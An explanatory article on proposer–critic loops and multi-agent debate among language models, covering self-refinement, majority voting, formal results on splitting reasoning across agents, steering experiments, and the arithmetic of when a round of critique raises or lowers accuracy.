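# Dialogue between proposer and critic agents: when critique improves reasoning and when it loses to imitation

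## What are proposers and critics, and what does mimicry mean here?

A proposer–critic loop is a procedure for getting better answers from language models. One agent, the proposer, writes a candidate answer or hypothesis. Another agent, the critic, looks for faults in it and describes them in words. The proposer then writes a revision, a new answer produced after reading the old one, and the loop may run again. The idea borrows from editing, peer review and argument among colleagues, and it shares their weakness, which is that people reading someone else's work may go along with it instead of correcting it. Much of the research on these loops studies when each of these happens.

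### The background terms

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. Tokens are common words or pieces of rarer ones. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model assigns high probability to the tokens that really came next in a huge body of text. To write, software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process is called sampling, and because it involves chance, the same question can produce different answers on different tries.

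A model can take into account only what fits in its context window, the limited text it processes at one time. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless a program puts it there. For this reason, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a model as a function without memory that takes a prompt and returns an answer. An agent is a model plus a harness, the program that assembles its prompts. The proposer receives a critic's objection only because the harness pastes it into the proposer's next prompt. The two agents are often the same model with different instructions. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, surveyed 151 debate designs from 141 studies and found that 81.5% of them used the same underlying model for every agent.

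Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of texts. In supervised fine-tuning, these texts are questions paired with worked answers, and training makes the model more likely to give those answers. The answers come from a mix of people and stronger models.

Reinforcement learning needs no worked answers. The model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from a verifier, meaning any source of a right-or-wrong signal, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Van Duijn and colleagues remark that it is typically easier to see whether an output is good than to create a good one. This is the basic reason to hope that critics can help, since a model that cannot reliably write the right answer might still notice a wrong one. It takes experiments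 to find out whether models are better at noticing their own mistakes than at avoiding them.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer and can read back as it continues. In the 2022 experiment that made the technique standard, Wei and co-authors put worked steps into the prompt, and accuracy on a set of grade-school word problems rose from 16% to 47%. Reinforcement learning has trained today's reasoning models to write such steps unprompted.

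### A short exchange about a price

A shop raises a price by 20% and later cuts it by 20%. How does the final price compare with the original?

Suppose the proposer answers that the price is unchanged, because plus 20 and minus 20 cancel. The critic objects that the second 20% comes off a larger base, since the cut applies to the raised price. The proposer revises, this time with numbers: 100 goes up to 120, 20% of 120 is 24, and 120 minus 24 leaves 96. The price has dropped by 4%. (The same thing happens with any percentage. A rise and then a fall by the fraction *p* multiply the price by (1 + *p*)(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*², which is always less than 1.)

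The critique here identified the faulty step and explained why it was wrong, but left the arithmetic to the proposer. A verifier would have returned only "wrong", and the proposer would have had to guess what to change. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) asked for feedback that was specific, pointing to the phrase at fault, and actionable, proposing a concrete change. Some agents called critics don't provide this. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), the critic's instructions are to point out flaws, write a corrected answer, and output only that answer. The critic's objections never enter the dialogue, so the final judge compares two answers without seeing any criticism of either.

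If the critic is replaced with a peer, an agent whose job is to answer the same question, the peer might read "unchanged" and write that it agrees. The reasoning has not improved, but two agents now give the wrong answer, and any procedure that counts votes will treat the second vote as evidence. If the proposer had written 96, the same easy agreement would have spread a right answer. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that either agent checked the answer.

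It can be hard to tell from a real transcript whether an agent checked its peer's answer or copied it. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange about the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guessed 225. Its peer calculated 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in all, which is correct. After reading this, the first agent worked out the 140 rubies for itself but got the emeralds wrong and arrived at 560. In the next round it agreed with 595 without showing any new calculation. Its work on the rubies was checking, if clumsy, but its final agreement could have been either checking or copying.

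### Four arrangements

In self-refinement, one model does everything. Madaan and colleagues gave it three prompts: one to answer, one to give feedback on the answer, and one to revise. Write *M* for the model, *x* for the question, *y*ₜ for the answer after *t* revisions and *f*ₜ for the feedback on that answer. Then each round consists of two calls:

*f*ₜ = *M*(feedback prompt, *x*, *y*ₜ)

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(revision prompt, *x*, *y*₀, *f*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *f*ₜ)

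The revision prompt includes the whole history so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends when the feedback includes a stop signal or after a set number of rounds, at most four in their experiments. In the price example, the model that wrote "unchanged" gets its own sentence back with a request to look for errors. Whatever produced the mistake may also keep the model from noticing it. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call this problem circularity in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*.

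A separate critic is an agent with its own instructions. It may also be a different model, or one trained for the job. *The Confident Liar* (2026) provides a clear example with three roles. A "Constructor" commits to an answer and explains its reasoning, an "Auditor" checks that reasoning for errors and gaps and must justify every challenge, and a "Synthesizer" reads the exchange and writes the final output. The wording of the critic's instructions is also a design choice. In *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), the critic is told to find inaccuracies and is never asked whether it agrees. This is meant to discourage sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with whatever is in front of them, but it also means the critic must find something wrong with 96.

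In debate among peers, no agent has the fixed role of critic. Several agents answer independently, then see each other's answers and reasons and answer again, for one or more rounds. Du and colleagues asked each agent to use the others' opinions as additional advice and give an updated response, which allows criticism but doesn't require it. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) object that the standard design shows agents their peers' answers without making them engage with any particular claim. Their version adds a step in which every agent writes advice to every other agent, so four agents send twelve messages before each revision. The advice may support or attack the recipient's reasoning, and the recipient can ignore it.

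Motger and colleagues count an exchange as debate only if at least two agents work on the same task and can present opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes self-refinement and one-way feedback from a critic. Other authors use the word more loosely, so it helps to check what each agent reads before comparing two "debate" results.

Debate before a judge adds an agent that chooses between answers but does not write them. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), an affirmative debater states a view, a negative debater is instructed to disagree with it, and the judge decides after each round whether the debate has produced a correct solution. If the rounds run out first, the judge extracts an answer from the whole debate. This works well on the price question if the affirmative debater starts with "unchanged". If it starts with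 96, the negative debater has to attack a correct answer, and the outcome depends on the judge. A single judge makes the final decision in 38.4% of the designs that Motger and colleagues surveyed.

These loops are recent. Self-Refine appeared in March 2023 and the first two debate papers followed that May, although Tayal and colleagues trace self-critique back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model evaluated outputs against written principles.

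### The rival that needs no dialogue

Majority voting involves no dialogue. A program independently samples several answers to the same question and takes the most common one. Researchers often call this self-consistency. Van Duijn and colleagues say it works because a complex problem usually has several lines of reasoning that lead to the correct answer. If five samples on the price question give "96" three times and "unchanged" twice, the vote returns 96.

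Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. Suppose that each sample has a 60% chance of being right, that the samples are independent, and that only one wrong answer is possible. A majority of five is then right about 68% of the time. If each sample has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 32% of the time. A question with a tempting wrong answer, like the one about the price, can easily put a model in the second situation, where taking more samples makes the majority less likely to be right. Critique may do better here, because one good objection could overturn an answer that every agent shares.

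That advantage has to hold in an equal-budget comparison, though, where both methods use the same amount of computation. In the main experiments of Bao and colleagues, four agents answered in each of five rounds, which makes twenty answers per question before counting any advice. A debate of this size should be compared with a vote over at least twenty samples.

Debates can also end in a vote. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) lists three usual ways of choosing a final answer: a majority vote, a judge, or consensus, where no agent still disagrees. The answers counted in a vote after a debate have already influenced one another, so the math differs from that of a vote among independent samples.

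### Imitation and copying

Mimicry here covers two things that happen at different times. One is imitation, which happens during training, when a developer fine-tunes a model to reproduce solutions written by an expert or a stronger model. After training on enough solved percentage problems, the model will probably write 100, 120, 96 by itself. Because training changes the model's parameters, the effect extends to every later question.

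Copying belongs to a dialogue. An agent adopts another agent's answer without checking the reasons, as the peer did with "unchanged". The parameters stay as they were, and the effect is gone once the transcript is. (Some papers, Bao and colleagues among them, write that agents "imitate" a majority when they mean copying in this sense.)

Critique is an alternative to imitation when an agent is learning, and to copying when agents are in a dialogue. In learning, critique shows the agent what is wrong with its own attempts, while imitation has it study someone else's correct ones. Critique has to teach something that carries over to new problems, and how it compares with imitation depends largely on whether correct solutions are available and how often the critic is right. In a dialogue, critique only has to fix the current answer. Its success depends on whether the agent reading an objection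 responds to the reason or to the number of agents on the other side, so a critic that teaches well could still lose an argument to three agents that agree with each other. It also depends on whether the agents make different mistakes, since agents that share an error have no reason to object to it.

The two kinds of mimicry may be connected, because training affects how readily an agent copies. Du and colleagues noticed that their agents were relatively "agreeable" and suspected that this came from fine-tuning on instructions or from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Tayal and colleagues warn that training on written feedback may have a similar effect, teaching a model to follow feedback even when it is wrong. Such a model could answer 96, read a mistaken objection that the two percentages cancel, and switch to "unchanged".

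## In what sense is a dialogue between agents a single chain of thought?

When a critic objects and a proposer revises, the two agents write one text in turns, and each reads what is already there before adding to it. A single model writing a chain of thought does much the same thing without the turns. Text plays the same role in both cases, and for one class of systems a theorem shows that any number of agents can be reduced to one. Conversely, some researchers have argued that a single reasoning model already carries on a kind of debate in its chain of thought.

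### Why writing out steps helps

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer is a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below, and the model runs the text through this stack once for every token it writes. A layer can use many parts of the text at once, through a mechanism called attention, so a single pass does a lot of work in parallel. But a pass can't carry out a long series of steps that each depend on the one before, because the number of layers limits the length of the series, and that number is the same for hard and easy questions.

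Writing down intermediate results gets around this limit. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so the lowest layer can use a result that took the whole stack to compute. With *L* layers and *n* written tokens, a computation can take roughly *n* × *L* sequential steps, while an immediate answer gets only *L*. In the price example, once the raised price, "120", is in the text, the next passes only have to take 20% of it.

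The standard test case is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so the model can't skip any of them. For the string 11100100, it can keep a running tally, writing 1 whenever the count so far is odd and 0 whenever it is even, which gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next digit, so the model can easily compute it in one pass. The last entry is the answer, 0, because the string has four 1s. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Amiri and co-authors that, for a simplified mathematical version of the transformer, a chain of thought that solves parity must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string.

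None of this depends on who wrote the tokens. A "120" from the critic is as useful to the next pass as a "120" from the proposer. If both agents are the same model and both receive the full transcript, the dialogue is one chain of thought into which the harness occasionally inserts a line such as "now look for errors". Most debate designs use one model for every agent, but many harnesses pass on less than the full transcript. They may send an agent's peers only its answer and a short explanation, in which case there are two chains connected only by those messages.

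### Several agents as one graph

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues built a formal model of such linked chains. It represents a system of agents as a graph with one node for each agent at each time step. A reasoning edge connects an agent's current node to its next one and carries the token the agent has just written to itself. A communication edge leads to another agent's next node and carries a token sent as a message. An agent may also broadcast the same token to all agents. A node takes in one token at a time, either the agent's own or one from outside, and adds it to that agent's context. Each agent gets an equal share of the *N*-token input, and one agent, called the manager, gives the final answer.

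Four numbers describe the cost of a system:

- Size is the number of points in the graph, which stands for the total computation.
- Depth is the length of the longest path through it, which stands for the time from question to answer.
- Width is the number of agents, *w*.
- Communication is the number of points at which an agent sends a message.

In a strict proposer–critic loop, one agent waits while the other writes. The longest path in the graph runs through everything either agent writes, so the graph is close to a single line and its depth is nearly as large as its size. A debate among peers has a wider graph because the agents write at the same time within a round, but each round has to wait for the one before.

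The main general result, conservation of size, is that any protocol for several agents has a single-agent equivalent with the same total computation up to a constant factor. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) prove it in an appendix to an earlier version of *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*. In the proof, one transformer plays all the agents in rotation. It writes a label for the agent whose turn it is, then the token that agent would have written, then the next agent's label, and so on. While writing for each agent, it attends only to the text that agent would have had in its context. The labels make the merged chain about twice as long as the separate chains combined, which is within the constant factor.

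The proof assumes that all the agents have the same parameters. It also assumes a context window that can hold everything at once, and people often split up a task to avoid needing one.

Depth is always at least size divided by width, so four agents can finish at most four times as fast as one agent doing all the work. Speeding up a task also requires more messages. If a fixed number of messages is enough for any input length and any number of agents, then one agent could already do the task in a fixed number of steps, so there would be nothing to speed up.

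### Three kinds of task

Splitting the work saves time on some tasks but not others. The table shows how each resource requirement grows with the input length *N*, the number of agents *w* and the number of lookups *k*, leaving out constant factors.

| Task | Total computation | Time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: find the value that goes with a key | *w* | constant | constant |
| State tracking: follow a sequence of changes | *N* | *N*/*w* + log *w* | *w* |
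| *k*-hop reasoning: chain *k* lookups together | at most *w* × *k* | *k* | *k* |

Recall is the simplest task. Every agent checks its own piece of the text for the key, and the one that finds it reports the value to the manager. More agents can cover a longer text without taking more time.

Computing parity is a state-tracking task, as is following the moves in a chess game or the variables in a program. Suppose four agents hold the pieces 11, 10, 01 and 00 of the string above. They compute the parities of their pieces simultaneously and get 0, 1, 1 and 0. The first agent sends its 0 to the second, which combines it with its own 1 and gets 1. Meanwhile, the third sends its 1 to the fourth, which also gets 1. The second then sends its result to the fourth, which combines the two 1s and gets 0, the parity of the whole string.

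The saving is trivial on eight digits. On 1,024 digits, one agent needs about 1,024 steps in a row, while 32 agents need about 32 steps for their own pieces and then five rounds of combining. The total work is slightly more, because the agents together still process all 1,024 digits and also do 31 combining steps.

In *k*-hop reasoning, extra agents save no time in the worst case, because each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. For example, one agent might know that *b*'s boss is *a*, and another that *a*'s friend is *c*. To answer "who is the friend of *b*'s boss?", the manager has to find out who the boss is before it can ask for the boss's friend. It broadcasts the first question, receives *a*, broadcasts the second and receives *c*.

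Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also ran these protocols on two Llama models from 2024 and compared them with majority voting. To test recall, they had the model find one fact hidden in texts of 10,000 to 100,000 words. Voting failed completely at five of the 121 combinations of text length and position, while the agents that divided up the text never scored below 70%. On parity, combining partial results beat voting by a wider margin as the strings got longer. On chained lookups, dividing the facts usually won, although voting sometimes did better at four hops, the shortest chains tested. The researchers suggest that at this length the risk of an error in one of the exchanges outweighs the difficulty of searching a longer text. They left out reasoning models, which tend to reason in their own way instead of following a protocol.

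The paper also has a theorem about voting. Suppose that every voter reads the whole string, but may write a chain of thought only about as long as the logarithm of the string's length. To solve parity by majority, the number of voters then has to grow faster than any power of *N*. With the combining protocol, *N* agents solve it perfectly in the same time. So independent short chains are a very poor substitute for a long one when the steps depend on each other. (A single agent with time to write *N* steps solves parity without any help.)

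### What this leaves for a critic to contribute

Conservation of size implies that adding a critic with the same parameters as the proposer can't make anything computable that the proposer couldn't compute alone, given enough tokens and a large enough context window. Splitting a chain between agents can save time and spread a long text over several context windows, but a critic that waits for its turn doesn't save time. Whatever it contributes has to come from some difference between it and the proposer.

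The difference may be information, as when the critic runs the proposer's code or looks up a source. It may be in the weights, because a different model may make different mistakes. The proof doesn't cover that case. One could probably extend it by packing two models into one larger transformer, but the single agent would then be bigger than either one. The difference may also come from training, since practice at finding faults may teach a model to notice things it would otherwise miss.

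Context is the least obvious of these differences. In the theorem, the designer chooses the merged agent's parameters so that it ignores every token that belongs to another agent. In a real model, anything in the context window may influence what comes next. A proposer that has just written "plus 20 and minus 20 cancel" still has that sentence in its context while it checks its work, whereas a critic that receives only the question and the answer does not. The fresh context adds no computing power in theory, but it could easily matter with a real model, because models tend to overlook errors in their own text.

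The formal model also leaves out most of what happens in a debate. It divides the input among the agents, whereas debaters normally all read the same question. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues place debate and voting outside its scope for this reason. In their view, these methods exploit the randomness of sampling, so they can reduce noise and recover from failures but can't extend what the system can compute in the worst case. The theorems also concern exact computation, in which agents follow their protocol perfectly and a critic would find nothing to correct. Experiments are needed to measure how often real critics catch errors.

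### Does one model's chain of thought contain a dialogue?

A single chain of thought may also contain a dialogue. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that reasoning models owe part of their success to such dialogue. In their account, reinforcement learning teaches a model to simulate several perspectives that ask questions, disagree and correct one another.

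The researchers compared two reasoning models with similar models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. They ran DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, on 8,262 problems from standard tests of logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four behaviours in every chain of thought: asking a question and answering it, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. On the same problem and at equal length, R1 was 34 percentage points more likely than V3 to ask and answer questions more than once, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective more than once. The gaps between QwQ and its counterpart were larger, at 46 and 38 points. The behaviours were also more frequent on hard problems.

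In one chemistry problem, R1's reasoning included an interruption to object that a compound was "cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene". V3's reasoning on the same problem contained no disagreement and ended with a wrong answer presented as a reasonable estimate.

These counts depend on a model's judgement, which the researchers checked against a human rater's. Agreement ranged from 0.63 for questions and answers to 0.86 for conflicts, where 1 is perfect, and agreement with a second model was higher. A bigger problem is that the labels also cover ordinary self-correction. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, and trying a different approach counts as a shift. A model that checks its work and abandons failed approaches will therefore score as conversational almost by definition, whether or not it is simulating anyone.

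Kim and colleagues also had Gemini estimate how many distinct voices each chain contained and fill in a short personality questionnaire for each voice. They tested the voice-counting on 1,196 transcripts of public debates with the speakers' names removed, and the estimates correlated strongly with the true number of speakers (0.86). But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test didn't measure how often Gemini would find several voices in a text by one person, which is the more worrying mistake here. The researchers take no position on whether a chain of thought is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

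### Steering and training experiments

Counting can't show that the conversational style causes better answers, so Kim and colleagues intervened inside a model. They used a smaller version of R1 with 8 billion parameters and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to some recognisable kind of text. Out of 32,768 features they chose one that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. While the model wrote, they added this feature to its activity at every token:

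*h*′ = *h* + *s* · *d*

Here *h* is the activity in one layer, *d* is the direction of the feature and *s* is the strength of the push.

The task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, the player can reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1% without steering to 54.8% at a strength of +10, and fell to 23.8% at −10. Positive steering also increased all four conversational behaviours. Randomly chosen conversational features helped more than random features of other kinds, by about four points on average, so disturbing the model doesn't fully explain the effect.

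Steering a single feature doubled accuracy, but that doesn't isolate dialogue as the cause. The same steering also added almost six explicit checks of the result to the average chain and increased backtracking. Perhaps the surprise feature makes the model question its last step, and this produces both the checks and the conversational tone. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which somewhat over a fifth of the effect passed through checking and similar habits. The rest was "direct", which means only that the habits they measured didn't account for it, so some unmeasured change could still explain both the style and the accuracy. If steering also made the chains longer, part of the gain might come from the extra serial computation.

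The training experiments are better evidence. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model with no instruction training, on Countdown for 250 steps of reinforcement learning. They rewarded correct answers and, to a small extent, the right format, but not conversation. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and the model began to ask itself questions and contradict itself more often. Its attempts at reconciliation hardly increased.

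They then applied the same reinforcement learning to three starting points: the untouched model, a model that had first learned to imitate 500 worked solutions written as dialogues among two to four characters, and a model that had first learned to imitate monologue solutions to the same problems. All the example solutions ended in correct answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was about 6% for the untouched model, 28% for the monologue model and 38% for the dialogue model.

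Qwen's dialogue version lost its lead and ended at almost the same accuracy as its monologue version. Llama-3.2-3B's dialogue version, however, had reached 40% at step 150, while its monologue version was stuck at around 18%. A caption in the paper describes both pairs as eventually converging, which conflicts with the paper's text about Llama. With different outcomes from only two small models, it is hard to say whether dialogue raises a model's final accuracy or only helps it get there sooner.

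The dialogues and monologues also seem to differ in how often they include mistakes. In the sample dialogue, one character gets 20 and notices that the target is 32, and another starts to recalculate. The sample monologue for the same puzzle goes straight to the right combination and verifies it. If these samples are typical, the model trained on dialogues learned from far more examples of failing and recovering than the model trained on monologues. That alone could explain a faster start in reinforcement learning, where a model has to recover from its own failed attempts. Monologues with the same false starts would make a fairer comparison.

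The dialogue-trained model also learned faster on an unrelated task, telling true political headlines from fabricated ones, but only a base model with no preparatory fine-tuning was used for comparison. The January abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* included claims of an advantage over both base models and monologue training. The later abstract, in the programme of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, includes only the advantage over base models. The omission doesn't withdraw the monologue result, but the advantage over base models is certainly the safer claim.

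In an earlier project, *DialogueReason*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make QwQ-32B reason as an explicit conversation among invented characters, with a new scene and cast for each question. They tested it by joining up to ten separate questions into one prompt. The original QwQ tended to handle such prompts badly, sometimes answering only the first question and sometimes jumping repeatedly between questions.

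On single questions, the dialogue version got 86.9% correct, slightly below the original's 88.1%. On ten questions at once it did better, with 78.6% against 75.1%, and on ten problems at once from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, it scored 37.7% against 26.7%. However, the dialogue version had received extra training on mathematics, and Shu and colleagues report no monologue version with the same training. The extra training probably isn't the whole explanation, since it didn't help on single questions. But the test rewards keeping unrelated questions apart, which is closer to dividing an input among agents than to criticism. A change of scene may help the model set aside the previous problem, even if no character corrects another.

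### Corrections that never appear in the text

All this work treats criticism as something that happens in the written chain of thought. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that much error correction leaves no trace there. The researchers planted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Reasoning models write their chain of thought in a marked block before their answer, so the researchers could score the two separately.

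On grade-school word problems, three models from the R1 family gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the reasoning left the error uncorrected and reached a wrong conclusion because of it. In one example, the reasoning concluded that the answer was $20, but the model then answered $18, which was correct. These models explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected it within its reasoning much more often, in 43% of cases on the word problems and 82% on harder mathematics. It reached the right answer without an explicit correction in another 20% and 11% of cases, respectively.

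The models might simply remember the answers from their training data, or they might ignore the reasoning and solve the problem afresh when they write the answer. Phan and colleagues repeated the test on newly made problems. They also tried hiding the question, so that only the faulty reasoning was available, and making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Silent recovery continued in each case.

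They then compared the models' internal activity in two sets of runs that ended in correct answers: ordinary runs with sound reasoning, and runs that silently recovered from a planted error. They subtracted the average activity of the first set from that of the second and called the result the critique vector. Translated into vocabulary, it corresponds to words such as "Wait", "Nope" and "However". Adding it during generation raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. The gains on ordinary benchmarks were small and didn't appear on all of them.

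Phan and colleagues derived their direction from error recovery, without looking for conversation, and still arrived at words of surprise and disagreement. This bears on Kim and colleagues' steering experiment, because such words may accompany checking whether or not any dialogue is involved. Both teams steered the same 8-billion-parameter version of R1, but they found their directions by different methods, and only a direct comparison would show whether they were changing the same thing in the model.

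Silent correction was much rarer when the models had made the mistakes themselves. Without planted errors, the smallest R1 model had the highest rate, reaching the right answer after wrong reasoning on 1.9% of all word problems. Its reasoning was wrong on 17.5% of them, so it corrected about one in nine of its own failures. One likely reason is that planted errors are mostly in problems the model can solve, while its own errors are concentrated in problems it can't. A high recovery rate on planted errors is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will criticise its own work.

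An outside critic can read only the transcript, which may contain errors even when the answer is right. A critic that correctly points out the error in "3 + 4 = 6" could lead the proposer to give up a correct answer of $18.

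## When does a round of critique raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

A revision can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Test scores from before and after a round of critique show only the net effect. Measuring how often each happens makes it possible to work out which proposers a given critic will help.

### The arithmetic of one round

Let *A* be the proposer's accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. The keep rate *k* is the chance that a right answer is still right after the revision, and the repair rate *c* is the chance that a wrong answer is right after it. (*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) introduced these measures as "confidence level" and "critique score".) Accuracy after the round is

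*A*′ = *kA* + *c*(1 − *A*)

Suppose a proposer keeps 95% of its right answers after critique (*k* = 0.95) and corrects 20% of its wrong ones (*c* = 0.20). A proposer that starts with 700 right answers out of 1,000 keeps 665 and corrects 60 of the 300 wrong ones, so it ends with 725. One that starts with 900 keeps 855 and corrects 20 of the 100 wrong ones, so it ends with 875. The same critic raises the weaker proposer's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and lowers the stronger one's by 2.5, because the stronger one has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

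A round of critique raises accuracy when *c*(1 − *A*) is greater than (1 − *k*)*A*. The repair rate, *c*, therefore has to be more than *A*/(1 − *A*) times the rate at which right answers turn wrong, 1 − *k*. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this multiplier grows quickly, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. If a proposer at 95% accuracy turns more than one in 19 of its right answers wrong, it will lose accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

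*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) shows this effect in real models revising their own answers. Llama-3.1-8B, working on grade-school word problems, and Llama-3.1-70B, working on yes/no questions about a text, each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the 70B model changed only 5%. Yet the 8B model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, while the 70B model's fell from 89.3% to 88.2%, because the 70B model started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones.

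Overall scores can hide these rates almost completely. Huang and co-authors reported that GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after a round of self-correction. Reitich works out that it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, but could have corrected anywhere from none to all of its nine wrong answers.

### Repeated rounds

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, apply the same step over and over. Some accuracy *L* stays the same from one round to the next, so that *L* = *kL* + *c*(1 − *L*). Solving for *L* gives

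*L* = *c* / (1 − *k* + *c*)

Subtracting the equation for *L* from the one for *A*′ gives *A*′ − *L* = (*k* − *c*)(*A* − *L*), so each round multiplies the distance from *L* by *k* − *c*. After *t* rounds,

*A*ₜ = *L* + (*k* − *c*)ᵗ(*A*₀ − *L*)

A right answer is normally more likely to survive a round than a wrong one is to be fixed, so *k* − *c* is between 0 and 1. Accuracy therefore approaches *L* over repeated rounds from any starting point, and a round raises accuracy exactly when *A* is below *L*.

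With the rates above, *L* is 0.20/0.25, or 80%, and each round removes a quarter of the remaining distance to *L*. The proposer that starts at 70% rises to 72.5% and then 74.4%, while the one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% and then 85.6%. After five rounds they are at 77.6% and 82.4%.

A model can have a repair rate above zero without any criticism taking place, if it ignores its old answer and solves each question afresh. Suppose such a model has a 90% chance of success on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half. Its accuracy is 50% in every round. But most of its right answers are to the easy questions, where it will probably succeed again, so its keep rate is 82% and its repair rate is 18%. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, argue that models do something close to this when they revise answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions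 without outside information.

### How well the formula fits

Yang and colleagues tested the formula with eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-8B, on eight datasets covering mathematics, programming, reading and general knowledge. Their prompt only asked the question again. They estimated *A*₀, *k* and *c* from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. Measured accuracy stayed close to the predicted curve and approached the predicted limit without passing it. In another test, they varied the share of correct first answers given to Llama-3-8B from 0% to 100%, and its final accuracy was about the same each time.

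The experiments covered only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset, using models from 2023 and 2024. The prompt only repeated the question, so no agent had to write a critique. This makes the experiments good evidence about repeated answering but weaker evidence about criticism.

The wording of the prompt can change the limit that accuracy approaches. When Yang and colleagues added "Are you sure?", Llama-3-8B changed more of its correct answers to word problems to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell toward a limit below its starting point. Zhang compared five revision prompts on yes/no questions and found that more forceful instructions to switch answers increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

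The equation for one round always holds for the answers used to measure the rates, because it follows from how the rates are defined. Predicting later rounds requires assuming that *k* and *c* stay constant and that only the correctness of the last answer matters. Yang and colleagues showed the model only its latest answer, so it could not draw on earlier ones. But the formula still treats all wrong answers alike, although a slip in the last line is probably easier to fix than a misread question. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same two-state model and describes it as a deliberate simplification.

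Reitich tested how well measured rates carry over to other questions. One model solved arithmetic problems after reading another model's worked solution, and each problem had one of five levels of nesting. Rates from an even mix of levels predicted accuracy on new problems with the same mix to within 0.8 points on average. When the new problems all had the same level, predictions from the same rates were off by an average of 7.1 points, compared with 3.8 points when using rates measured separately for each level. The same critic may therefore do better or worse on a different mix of problems.

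The rates also depend on which agent reads the other's work. Llama 3.2's accuracy on 500 problems fell from 83.8% to 67.4% after it read Mistral's solutions, while Mistral's rose from 34.6% to 85.2% after it read Llama's. Their different starting accuracies don't fully explain this, because the two sets of rates also imply very different limits, 59% and 93%.

### Adding a separate critic

With a separate critic, *k* and *c* each combine something the critic does with something the proposer does. Suppose the critic flags wrong answers at rate *d* (detection) and right answers at rate *f* (false alarms). The proposer repairs a flagged wrong answer at rate *r* and spoils a flagged right one at rate *s*. Answers without a flag stand. Then *c* = *dr* and *k* = 1 − *fs*, and critique pays when

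(1 − *A*)*dr* > *Afs*

In an invented example, a proposer answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a critic flags 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. If the proposer corrects half of the flagged wrong answers and spoils half of the flagged right ones, it gains 30 right answers and loses 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. If the critic flagged only 2% of the right answers instead of 10%, the proposer would lose only 9, and accuracy would rise to 92.1%. Accuracy would stay at 90% if the critic flagged about 6.7% of the right answers.

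For a proposer this good, reducing the critic's false alarms raises accuracy more than improving its detection of wrong answers. If the critic caught every wrong answer but still flagged 10% of the right ones, accuracy would reach only 90.5%.

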